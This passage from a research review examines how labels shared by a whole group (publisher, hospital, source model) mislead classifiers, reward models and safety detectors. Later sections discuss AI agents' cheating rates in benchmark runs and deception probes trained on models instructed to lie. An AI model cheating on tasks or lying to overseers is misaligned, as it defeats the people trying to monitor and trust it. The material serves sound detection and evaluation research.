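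Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to separate reliable news articles from unreliable ones. The articles came from NELA, a large collection gathered directly from publishers' sites. The usual test splits the articles at random, so articles from the same site appear in both the training and the test data. They compared this with a split by site, in which every site in the test data is new to the classifier. In a third test, they kept the random split but shuffled the labels among the sites, so that all of the BBC's articles might be labeled "unreliable". The shuffled labels carry no information about reliability, so a classifier can do well only by recognizing the site.

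| Classifier and input | Random split | Split by site | Random split, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, title and text | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

The best classifier scored 96.9% on the real labels and 95.0% on meaningless shuffled labels, where guessing would give 50%. Its score on the real labels is therefore no evidence that it can detect unreliable news. The stronger classifiers with more text also relied on memory more easily. With shuffled labels, logistic regression kept 59% of its advantage over guessing, while RoBERTa kept 69% with titles alone and 96% with the full text.

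The shuffled test shows that a classifier can score well by memorizing sites, but the classifier trained on the real labels must also have learned something that applies to new sites, since it was 80.4% accurate on them. That figure is an average of five splits, whose results ranged from below 60% to above 90%. The classifier did best on sites that resembled training sites with the same label. Taking the majority verdict over all of a site's articles raised accuracy only to 85%, and some sites with more than 1,000 articles were still misclassified, as we would expect if the errors depend on a site's style.

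All these accuracies measure agreement with the site's label, even in the split by site. A detector that correctly passed the *Daily Mail* article would be marked wrong. Zhou and colleagues had no labels for individual articles in this collection, so their experiment can reveal memorization but not how well the classifiers judged articles.

### A contest with both kinds of label

Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues (2019) report in *SemEval-2019 Task 4* on a contest that did have such labels. The task was to detect hyperpartisan news, meaning articles that ignore opposing views or attack them fiercely. The organizers supplied 754,000 articles from 383 publishers, labeled by publisher, and 1,273 political articles labeled one by one, each by three people. They released 645 of the individually labeled articles for training and kept 628, half of them hyperpartisan, for the test. No publisher appeared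 in both sets.

The three best teams trained their classifiers on the individually labeled articles and got 81% to 82% of the test articles right. Kiesel and colleagues name five teams that trained only on publisher labels, which scored 73%, 73%, 68%, 60% and 58%. The classifiers trained on a few hundred individual labels were more accurate than those trained on several hundred thousand group labels, but the teams also used different methods, which may explain part of the gap. Three of the five publisher-label teams found more than 90% of the hyperpartisan articles, but only 55% to 62% of the articles they flagged were hyperpartisan.

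The organizers also scored 28 of the teams on a separate test set labeled by publisher. The team that came first on that set, and would have won a contest scored only by publisher, came 27th out of 42 on individual labels. Across the 28 teams, the rank correlation between the two results was 0.04. Teams could enter different systems for the two tests, which may have weakened the correlation.

Kiesel and colleagues had expected the size of the publisher-labeled set to make up for its errors. It didn't, and they suspect this is because the mislabeled articles are the most informative ones. Balanced articles from hyperpartisan publishers and hyperpartisan articles from mainstream ones would help a classifier separate partisanship from house style, but publisher labels get both kinds wrong. For AI agents, the equivalents are an honest run by a model that often cheats and a cheating run by a model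 that rarely does.

Three teams trained a first classifier on individual labels, ran it on the large set of publisher-labeled articles and discarded those where its prediction disagreed with the publisher's label. They scored between 74% and 79%, better than any team that used publisher labels alone, but their method needs individual labels to begin with. More recently, *Embedding-Based Approaches to Hyperpartisan News Detection* (2025) used the contest's data but left out the publisher-labeled set because its labels were too noisy.

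### The same classifiers trained both ways

Yeh (2019), in *Using Publisher Partisanship for Partisan News Detection*, ran the most direct comparison. Yeh trained simple classifiers with six sets of features, such as word counts, writing style and topic, once on publisher labels and once on article labels, then tested both versions on the same individually labeled articles. The English data came from the SemEval contest and the Dutch data from 11 newspapers published by DPG Media.

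The table gives F1 scores for the best set of features in each case. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged articles that are partisan) and recall (the share of partisan articles that the classifier flags).

| Training labels | English articles | F1, English | Dutch articles | F1, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (call every article partisan) | 0 | 53.9 | 0 | 41.6 |
| Publisher labels | 300,000 | 62.8 | 103,812 | 48.8 |
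| Article labels | about 390 | 72.6 | about 460 | 59.0 |

Publisher labels helped, but they achieved only about half the improvement that article labels did. The English classifiers trained on publisher labels had a recall of 80% to 97% and a precision of only 43% to 52%. Such a classifier could screen a large archive before people read the articles it flags.

Individual labels did not always produce higher scores. With writing style as the only input, the English scores were nearly equal, at 62.8 and 63.3. With word counts as input, the Dutch classifier scored higher with publisher labels than with individual labels (48.7 to 40.3), perhaps because 460 articles are too few for a classifier that has to weigh tens of thousands of possible words.

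On the English data, Yeh got about the same result from 5,000 publisher-labeled articles as from 300,000. Adding publishers to the training set helped slightly, but the choice of publishers mattered more. These results agree with the argument that more runs from the same few models would not average out the models' habits.

Yeh also measured how misleading it is to validate a classifier on group labels. The English word-count classifier had an F1 of 90.6 on new articles from publishers in its training data, 65.4 on articles from other publishers, and 59.8 against article labels. The last test set had a smaller share of partisan articles, which by itself lowers F1. Holding out publishers gave a more realistic score, but choosing classifiers by that score did not produce better ones. Removing the features that best identified publishers raised the English word-count score from 59.8 to 63.4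 but lowered the Dutch one from 49.2 to 48.2.

In the Dutch data, a newspaper's label was almost unrelated to whether its articles were partisan. Yeh classed three newspapers as partisan because their subscribers placed themselves furthest to the left, not because of the articles' content. Among the articles that readers later judged, 26.9% from these three were partisan, compared with 25.4% from the other eight. The label error was 52%, slightly above the 50% expected from random labels. A perfect detector of partisan articles would have an AUROC of only 0.508 against these publisher labels, by the formula given earlier for AUROC against model labels.

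It is therefore surprising that classifiers trained on them beat the baseline at all. They may have learned a difference in subject matter, such as political analysis against local news, that correlates with partisanship. The Dutch scores also depend on unreliable reader judgments. Agreement between readers was 0.18 for the Dutch articles, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.40 for the English articles.

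### House style and the case for publisher labels

Xiao and Mayer (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 248 papers on detecting misinformation with machine learning. They object to the claim that a label for a whole site can quickly establish the quality of its articles. They cite earlier work in which such labels were poor proxies for the truth of individual articles and hid differences in quality between subjects.

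Xiao and Mayer also tested a published classifier whose training data took all its true articles from the news agency Reuters. They gave it new articles from Reuters and *The New York Times*, half of which they had made false by changing names, negating verbs and altering figures while keeping the style. Its accuracy fell from 99.5% on its original dataset to about 50%. It labeled 2% of the falsified Reuters articles as true, but 74% of the falsified *New York Times* articles. This is puzzling, since a classifier that treated Reuters style as a sign of truth should have accepted more of the falsified Reuters articles. Still, its labels depended far more on the outlet than on whether the facts were right.

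*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) makes a serious case for publisher labels despite these problems. It accepts that the labels are noisy and that a classifier trained on few publishers may only learn to tell house styles apart. But news changes faster than experts can check it, and individually labeled datasets tend to be small and cover few events. The paper therefore introduces a large publisher-labeled benchmark to test how detectors cope with new periods, events, topics and publishers. Detectors had particular trouble with unfamiliar classes of publisher, while the passage of years affected them less than expected. There were also early signs that training on so many different publishers helps a detector generalize. The paper uses the labels mainly to compare performance across conditions, which requires less accuracy from each label than judging an individual article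 does.

A publisher label is also less informative about a single article when the publisher's articles vary more. Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, estimated the political slant of more than 9 million US newspaper articles. Among journalists who changed newspapers, the outlet explained 20% of the variation in slant, the journalist 8%, and the tendency of like-minded journalists and outlets to pair up another 7%. The remaining 65% or so came from other sources, including changes over time and differences among single articles. These percentages are approximate because the slant scores are a classifier's estimates, based on which party's politicians had shared similar articles.

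### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Each image had its own label, drawn from the radiologist's report, so the experiment shows what a network does when it has individual labels but the group is also a strong clue.

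Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Some of the gap may come from the labels, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. A network trained to identify the hospital each image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

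Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well on their own patients, at 0.802 and 0.750. The high pooled score therefore reflects the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals, not better reading of the X-rays.

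To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. The AUROC for the hospital alone in the table is calculated from the two hospitals' pneumonia rates.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
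|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. With unequal rates, it appeared to improve at those hospitals but not in Indiana. The Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. The gap between the last two columns is statistically significant in all four unequal sets.

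One clue to the hospital was the metal marker that technicians put on the patient to show left and right, which looked different at different hospitals. Cropping out the marker would not have solved the problem, because most small regions of an image were enough to identify an NIH X-ray. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients every time, because the two departments used different scanners. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% among inpatients and 32.8% among emergency patients. Zech and colleagues noticed the scanner difference only after looking through the images by hand.

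### What carries over to language models

The shortcut arose in these experiments because a classifier could recognize the group from the content and the rates differed widely between groups. Both conditions also hold for language models. A classifier can recognize chat models from their text, and their rates can differ as widely as those of the hospitals. Ranking X-rays by hospital gives almost the same AUROC as the 0.86 from ranking runs by source model in the earlier example of Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra. Group labels should encourage the shortcut more than the individual labels Zech and colleagues used. Those labels penalized the network whenever it called a healthy Mount Sinai patient sick, whereas a label copied from the source model never penalizes a classifier for recognizing that model.

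The shuffled-label test also works for AI models if there are enough of them. With two models, shuffling either keeps the labels or swaps them, and a classifier would do equally well either way. With 20, a team can reassign the scores at random many times and see how much of its detector's apparent accuracy remains. Splitting by source, which for AI means testing the detector on models left out of its training, is harder with 20 models than with 383 publishers. Each test covers only a few models, so the results may vary as widely as they did for Zhou and colleagues.

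AI teams have the advantage that they can give every model the same prompts, whereas newspapers choose their own stories and hospitals have different patients. With the same prompts, a classifier can't use the subject of the task to identify which model produced an output, though it could still use differences in style.

However, a model's score may predict its individual outputs less well than a publisher's rating predicts its articles. Yeh notes that some of the hyperpartisan publishers in the English data resembled propaganda outlets and were consistently partisan. Few AI models misbehave that consistently, and how often they misbehave depends on the prompt. Models with similar scores are more like the Dutch newspapers, whose group labels were almost unrelated to their articles.

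The value of recognizing the source also differs. Zhou and colleagues point out that a news service can block known unreliable sites with a simple list, so it needs a classifier mainly for new ones. A company monitoring its own agents usually knows which model produced each run, so a detector that has learned to recognize the model only duplicates information already in the company's logs.

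## Preference pairs and reward models labelled by which model wrote the response

Rank labels mark the larger or higher-ranked model's answer in each pair as the better one. Training a language model on these labels sometimes works well. In the best-known case, a student model learned as much from such pairs as from pairs that GPT-4o had judged. Another team got much smaller gains. Audits of preference data show that a classifier can often predict the preferred response just from knowing which models wrote the responses. Most of these experiments measure general quality, not safety.

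### How a model learns from pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. A reward model gives each response a score r, and its training usually minimizes the loss

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Developers then train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

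Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It trains the language model π directly and compares it with π_ref, a frozen copy from before training. In the loss above, DPO replaces r(y) with

β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

This measures how much more likely the response has become since training began, scaled by β. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. Both methods depend only on the difference between the two responses, so the chosen one can be poor as long as the rejected one is worse.

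### The case for labels by model size

Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that the gap in quality between two weak responses can improve a student model whose own responses are already better than both. They first tested it on the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but using DPO to make it prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average from 5.9 to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it, so the student learned the direction of the difference within each pair.

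For their main experiment, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had finished supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. Its developers had built their preference data from strong models' responses, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced every chosen response with one from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected response with one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They also tried two other pairs, and had GPT-4o relabel the best of the three datasets.

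| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, labeled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3's original data | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5 on these benchmarks, so the student scored well above the model that wrote its "good" examples. GPT-4o agreed with the size label on 80.5% of the pairs. Switching the other 19.5% to GPT-4o's choice did not raise the average, so these disagreements seem to have done little harm. The recipe also raised the score of a second student, OLMo 2 7B, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its developers' own preference data. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Olmo 3 used both size-labeled and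 judged pairs and found that the two provide complementary signals.

Preferring the larger model's responses does not always improve the student. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The student's performance rose with the gap between the two models' average quality ratings from GPT-4o, then leveled off once the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale. The student got worse when trained to prefer the 72B model's responses over those of the 32B or 14B model. In both cases, the preferred and rejected responses became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid answers better than its own.

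### What the theorem assumes

Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning can work in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Each input is a vector of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and its correct label depends on which side of a plane it lies. Every model is a direction in the same space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one, θ*. A student learns from two teachers, one more accurate than the other. The better teacher's answer is always labelled "chosen" and the worse teacher's "rejected", even when the better teacher is wrong.

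On average, each training step moves the student along θ_c − θ_r, the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length 1. The better teacher is closer to θ*, so this difference always points partly toward θ*. The rest of it comes from the teachers' errors. The proof requires that

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0·e

Here α_c, α_r and α_0 are the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with θ*. The term e measures how strongly the teachers' errors push the student further into its own errors. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, e is close to zero when d is large, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student once d exceeds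 2,000.

The assumption of random errors is the hardest to accept for language models. Responses from two real models differ consistently in length, formatting and vocabulary across prompts, and those differences may well coincide with a weakness of the student. The proof also requires a suitable learning rate and a limited number of training steps, because a student that trains for too long starts to learn the teachers' errors.

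### Reasoning tasks and the accuracy of size labels

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the method to models that reason step by step. They trained Nemotron 8B on pairs that ranked a 7B model's reasoning above a 3B model's, without checking the answers. Its mathematics improved about as much as it did with pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 in which a checker had confirmed that the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong. Using a stronger model to write the chosen responses added little in mathematics, the subject of the training data, but steadily improved results in science and coding.

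Lee and colleagues also tested how much the correctness of the chosen answer matters. They took one model's responses to 3,500 mathematics problems and built four datasets, one for each combination of correct and incorrect answers as the chosen and rejected responses. The student started at about 71.1%. It rose to 73.0% when trained to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones, and to 71.9% with the least helpful combination, in which both answers were incorrect. Even choosing incorrect answers over correct ones produced a gain. They conclude that much of the useful signal is in the quality of the reasoning, which can be good even if the final answer is wrong. An improvement in the student is therefore weak evidence that the labels were right.

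Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed check of size labels in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*. They built seven sets of response pairs, each from a larger and a smaller model of one family, and compared the responses with known correct answers. These answers can confirm or contradict a label only if exactly one of the two responses is correct. The table also shows how the average score of their student model, Qwen3 8B, changed after training on each set.

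| Larger over smaller model | Task | Pairs with exactly one correct response | Size label right on those pairs | Change in student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B over 1.5B | Reasoning | 23.6% | 66.3% | +4.7 |
| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | Reasoning | 20.3% | 66.8% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | Reasoning | 18.8% | 66.7% | +0.8 |
| Search-R1 7B over 3B | Search | 21.3% | 88.2% | +3.0 |
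| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | Search | 19.2% | 89.0% | +2.2 |
| AceSearcher 7B over 3B | Search | 20.8% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | Search | 17.6% | 89.1% | +0.2 |

In the DeepSeek-R1 set, the gold answers confirm the label on 15.6% of all pairs, contradict it on 8.0% and leave 76.4% undecided, mostly because both responses are wrong. One wrong response may have better reasoning than the other, but this audit can't detect that. As Sun and colleagues stress, the percentages in the fourth column therefore don't give the accuracy of all the labels.

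The student gained most from the set with the least accurate labels and least from the set with the most accurate ones. Label accuracy hardly varies within each task, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of better labels. But they show that labels at most 66% accurate on the decidable pairs can produce a large gain. The search labels may look better partly because Sun and colleagues removed responses with formatting errors from the larger models but not from the smaller ones, which made correct formatting a clue to the label.

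With another family, ZeroSearch, training the student to prefer the 7B model's responses over the 3B model's lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of questions that require several searches. ZeroSearch models learn to search with a simulated search engine instead of a real one. Sun and colleagues suspect that different simulators gave the two models tasks of different difficulty, so the models differed in more than ability. A second family trained in a similar way also failed to improve the student. A team that labelled pairs by model size alone would have found the problem only by testing the finished student.

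### The shortcut in a single pair of models

Curci and colleagues explain how a fixed pair of models can mislead the student. Take any feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as a bold heading. Suppose it appears in a share p_c of the larger model's responses and a share p_r of the smaller model's. A very simple classifier picks the response that has the feature, and tosses a coin if both or neither have it. If the two models write independently, it picks the "chosen" response with probability

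p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[p_c·p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)]

The first term covers pairs in which only the larger model's response has the feature, and the second covers the coin tosses. Multiplying out, the p_c·p_r terms cancel, leaving

accuracy = ½ + ½(p_c − p_r)

If the smaller model uses the feature more often, the classifier picks the response without it, and the accuracy is ½ + ½(p_r − p_c). A heading that appears in 90% of one model's responses and 10% of the other's therefore predicts 90% of the labels. Adding prompts would not lower this accuracy, because the same model's response is always labelled as chosen.

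The formula holds even if the models don't write independently, because the share of pairs in which only the larger model has the feature, minus the share in which only the smaller one does, always equals p_c − p_r. It therefore applies to correctness as well. In the audit by Sun and colleagues, the larger model's responses were correct more often by 6 to 8 percentage points in reasoning and 14 to 16 points in search. A grader that identified every correct response but used no other information would predict only 53% to 54% of the reasoning labels and 57% to 58% of the search labels. Any habit whose frequency differs by 20 points between the models would predict the label better than correctness does, at 60%.

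Averages over a dataset can also hide a shortcut. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 90% of its mathematics answers and 10% of its other answers, while the smaller model does the opposite. If half the prompts are mathematical, both models use headings 50% of the time, so headings seem unrelated to the label. A student that can recognize a mathematics problem can still use headings to predict 90% of the labels.

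When many models supply the responses and a judge picks the winner, the judge sometimes chooses and sometimes rejects responses from a model with a given habit. The accuracy of using that habit as a shortcut then depends on the average difference in the habit between chosen and rejected responses, which is zero if the habit is unrelated to quality. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut will still partly work if, for instance, stronger models tend to write longer answers.

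### Single pairs against judged data

To test this, Curci and colleagues started with the preference data for a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the responses and an AI judge ranked them. They kept the prompts but regenerated the responses with one pair of models at a time, always marking the larger model's response as preferred. The table shows each student's average change in benchmark score. The last column shows the results of their attempted fix, which used responses from nine models instead of two.

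| Student | Judged data from many models | Average of five single pairs | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +4.80 | −0.14 | not tested |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The OLMo 2 figures are averages over four benchmarks, and the other figures are averages over seven. For OLMo 2, the five single pairs ranged from −0.88 to +0.67, so none came close to the result from the judged data. Curci and colleagues also tried lower learning rates for the single pairs, because the usual rates often damaged the students.

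During training, the students learned to rank the single pairs about 27 percentage points more accurately than the judged pairs, yet improved less on benchmarks, as they would if they had learned a shortcut. Length was an obvious possible shortcut in some sets, because Gemma 2 27B wrote the longer answer in 87% of its pairs with the 9B version. But the OLMo 2 pairs were almost equal in length and still gave poor results. Curci and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bold text and bullet points, for two sets of answers to school mathematics problems. It separated chosen from rejected answers with an AUROC of 0.83 in one set and 1.00 in the other. They did not remove these features and retrain the students, so the evidence that formatting caused the poor results is indirect.

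The comparison with judged data also changes the number of source models, which models they are and whether a judge is used, all at once. The version with nine source models partly separates these changes. Model size is a poor guide to quality across families, so Curci and colleagues sorted the nine models into three tiers by their average scores on mathematics, coding and instruction-following benchmarks. For each prompt, they drew two models from different tiers and treated the response from the higher tier as the preferred one. This is probably the closest published test of training on leaderboard ranks. For three of the four students, it did better than the average single pair but closed only 16% to 39% of the gap to the judged data. It did not help the fourth, Mistral 7B.

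Sun and colleagues got a similar result when they trained their student on all three reasoning sets together. It scored 74.9, about the same as the average for the three sets used separately (75.1) and below the best of them (77.2). Adding source models seems to protect against a bad choice of pair more than it improves on a good one.

It is still unclear why Geng and colleagues got such good results from single pairs of models. Curci and colleagues did not test the Qwen 2.5 pair that worked best for Geng and colleagues, and most of the students they trained were smaller or had already completed their developers' full training. For OLMo 2 1B, some pairs also came from two models far stronger than the student, and two of the pairings that Geng and colleagues found harmful were of this kind. The models' strength can't be the whole explanation, because pairs with a rejected model as small as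 Qwen3 0.6B did little better. The two studies show that the method depends heavily on the choice of models, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to choose them in advance.

### Source identity in pairs that people judged

Individual human labels don't remove the problem if some source models win much more often than others. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people watched a video clip and chose the better of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. The version they audited has descriptions from seven models, and each pair compares two different models. After excluding ties, they had 1,625 pairs.

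The researchers gave a logistic regression only the length of each description and the name of the model that wrote it, not the text or the video. The table compares it with judges they fine-tuned from 7B models. The scores are weighted F1, on which random guessing gets about 50. The last column covers the 552 pairs in which people preferred the description from the model with the lower win rate.

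| Predictor | All pairs | Pairs where the win rate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Length and source model only | 65.8 | 9.8 |
| Judge that reads both descriptions | 66.5 | 20.4 |
| Judge that also has video and audio | 66.8 | 27.5 |

Across all pairs, the three predictors perform almost equally well. The fine-tuned judges did not receive the models' names but could infer them from the text, since a simple word-based classifier named the right model 99.5% of the time. The models' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. When a person preferred the response from the model with the lower win rate, the fine-tuned judges still chose the other response 63% to 80% of the time.

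Yang and colleagues then tried to remove the cue. They trained a reward model that added separate scores for content, length and source. During training they penalized the content score for correlating with a description's length or its source's win rate, and at test time they used only the content score. With the penalty, the version that read only the text fell from 61.3 to 50.5, and the version with video and audio fell from 58.2 to 46.2, so the judges had learned almost nothing usable beyond length and source.

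The human labels could still be right. One model may describe emotions better than another, in which case favoring it is reasonable on average, and Yang and colleagues caution that the penalty may have removed real signs of quality that go along with style. But in the audit, labeling every pair by the models' win rates would contradict the human choice for 552 of the 1,625 pairs, a label error of 34%.

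Benchmarks of human preferences between AI-generated videos show the same pattern. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *IsoVRBench* that 74.1% to 78.2% of the labels in these benchmarks can be predicted from only which two models made the videos. A predictor that never sees the videos can beat most leading reward models on these benchmarks.

To find out what the reward models had missed, Li and colleagues made pairs of videos that differ in only one respect. In one test they cut a video into six segments and shuffled them, which keeps every frame but puts events in the wrong order. Human raters preferred the original every time, while the best of nine reward models did so in 60.8% of pairs. The same models were much better at telling a strong video generator from a weaker one, with the best reaching 89.6%.

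Li and colleagues also trained a reward model on 160,000 such pairs without any human preference labels. In five of their eight kinds of pair, the same generator made both videos, so the generator's identity could not predict the label. These five provided most of the benefit on outside benchmarks. On one benchmark, the reward model scored higher than a similar one trained on human preferences (60.1% to 56.3%), but it scored lower on three others. Li and colleagues also used each reward model to train a video generator. In a three-way test, people preferred the new reward model's generator in 55.4% of its comparisons, and the generator trained with the human-preference model in 43.3%. Pairs from a single source model are thus a practical alternative to rank labels, although someone still has to know which response is better.

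### Why noisy labels can improve a policy but make a poor judge

A policy, meaning a model that writes responses, can improve from training on labels that would make a bad detector. This is partly because errors in different directions largely cancel over many pairs, while any consistent advantage of the chosen responses adds up. The same averaging lets an inaccurate judge rank models correctly.

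A policy also starts with abilities of its own, so the labels only need to push it slightly in the right direction. In the logistic regression setting, suppose the student has 80% accuracy, the teachers have 70% and 60%, and the errors of all three are unrelated. A classifier that used only the difference between the teachers, θ_c − θ_r, would be right 57% of the time, which is worse than either teacher. Adding the right amount of that difference to the student raises its accuracy from 80.0% to 80.2%. A signal too weak to judge single cases can therefore still improve a model that is already competent. Geng and colleagues' real students gained far more than this, so the simple setting understates how much good pairs can help.

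Benchmark scores also depend little on style, so a student that picks up the larger model's headings along with its better arithmetic loses nothing on a mathematics test. But a detector that has learned to look for headings misjudges careful answers that lack them. The delta learning experiments graded the student's responses, so their gains don't show that a reward model trained on the same pairs would score single responses correctly. Such a reward model could also harm later training, because a policy that optimizes for its scores will exaggerate whatever the reward model favors, much as Llama 3.2 3B went from 6 headings to 81.

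### Safer responses are not always safe

Rank labels have a further problem in safety work, because a preference records only which response is better. The loss for a reward model doesn't change if we add the same constant to the scores of both responses to a prompt, so no particular score marks the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Preference labels can be poor safety labels even when people compared the responses individually. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to classify the responses in two widely used datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" means the safer of two responses, but GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the chosen responses as unsafe. In HH-RLHF, "rejected" often means less helpful, and it classified 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe. If a detector were trained with "chosen" as safe and "rejected" as unsafe, most of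 the safe labels in the first dataset and most of the unsafe labels in the second would therefore be wrong. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one before training their own models.

Labels based on safety rankings would have both this problem and the errors of group labels. Suppose a team pairs runs by two models on the same task and always chooses the run of the model with the lower cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. If the two models cheat independently, the published rates give the following results.

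| Chosen over rejected | Only the rejected run cheats | Only the chosen run cheats | No difference in cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra over Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.3% | 0.3% | 37.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra over Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 0.8% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.7 over Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.8% | 18.9% | 50.2% |

The first row looks promising for training a policy, since the label is almost never backwards. In the second row, 95% of the pairs contain no information about cheating, so a student trained on them mostly learns how the two models differ in other ways. In the third row, half of the chosen runs are cheating runs. In all three rows, the label depends entirely on which model wrote the response.

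Several responses can safely share some information. Lyu and Rahmani's *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes a labeling method in which a language model answers fixed questions about each prompt, such as whether it asks for step-by-step instructions on a sensitive topic. The model answers these questions once per prompt, and the answers apply to every response to that prompt. Separate questions cover each response, such as whether it is a refusal. Written rules then turn the answers into a verdict on each response, and the one with the better verdict becomes the chosen response.

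Lyu and Rahmani compared this with an earlier version in which the language model interpreted the prompt again for every response, so that two responses to one request could be judged under different readings of it. They trained the same model five times with each set of labels, using 465 pairs. With the shared readings, its refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones was 2.99 percentage points lower. They found no detectable difference in how often it refused toxic requests. The experiment is small and exploratory, and a shared reading can be wrong for every response to a prompt. But the reading concerns the prompt, which is the same for all the responses, and each response is still judged on what it says. A label copied from the source model's safety score involves no such judgement of the individual response.

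## Safety detectors trained on labels shared by a whole model or condition

Most of the evidence on safety detectors trained with group labels concerns condition labels, not benchmark scores. A condition label is given to every response to an instruction to lie, or every response from a model trained to misbehave, so it can be wrong for individual responses, just as a label based on a benchmark score can. Condition labels can be more accurate than score-based labels because researchers can choose an instruction that the model nearly always obeys. But a detector trained on them may still learn to recognize the instruction instead of the lie.

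### Honest and deceptive instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for training deception probes that several later studies have adopted. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Researchers insert a short factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, into the conversation as if the model had written it. They do this once after a prompt telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They record the model's activations on all but the last five tokens of the statement, so that the probe has no information about whether the statement turns out to be true. They then train a logistic regression to predict from these activations which prompt the model received. The training label "deceptive" therefore means only that the deceptive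 prompt was present.

For answers that the model writes itself, *The Truth Was Never Gone*, by Dylan Jayabahu, gives a formula for how often "was told to deceive" agrees with "lied". It applies to adversarial trials, in which obeying the deceptive instruction means lying, and it assumes that the model faces each trial once under each instruction. Under the honest instruction, the two labels agree when the model tells the truth. Under the deceptive one, they agree when it lies. So

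agreement = ½ [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

If the lying rates are 2% and 80%, the labels are correct for ½ (0.98 + 0.80), or 89%, of the answers. Another 10% are truthful answers labeled "deceptive", and 1% are lies labeled "honest".

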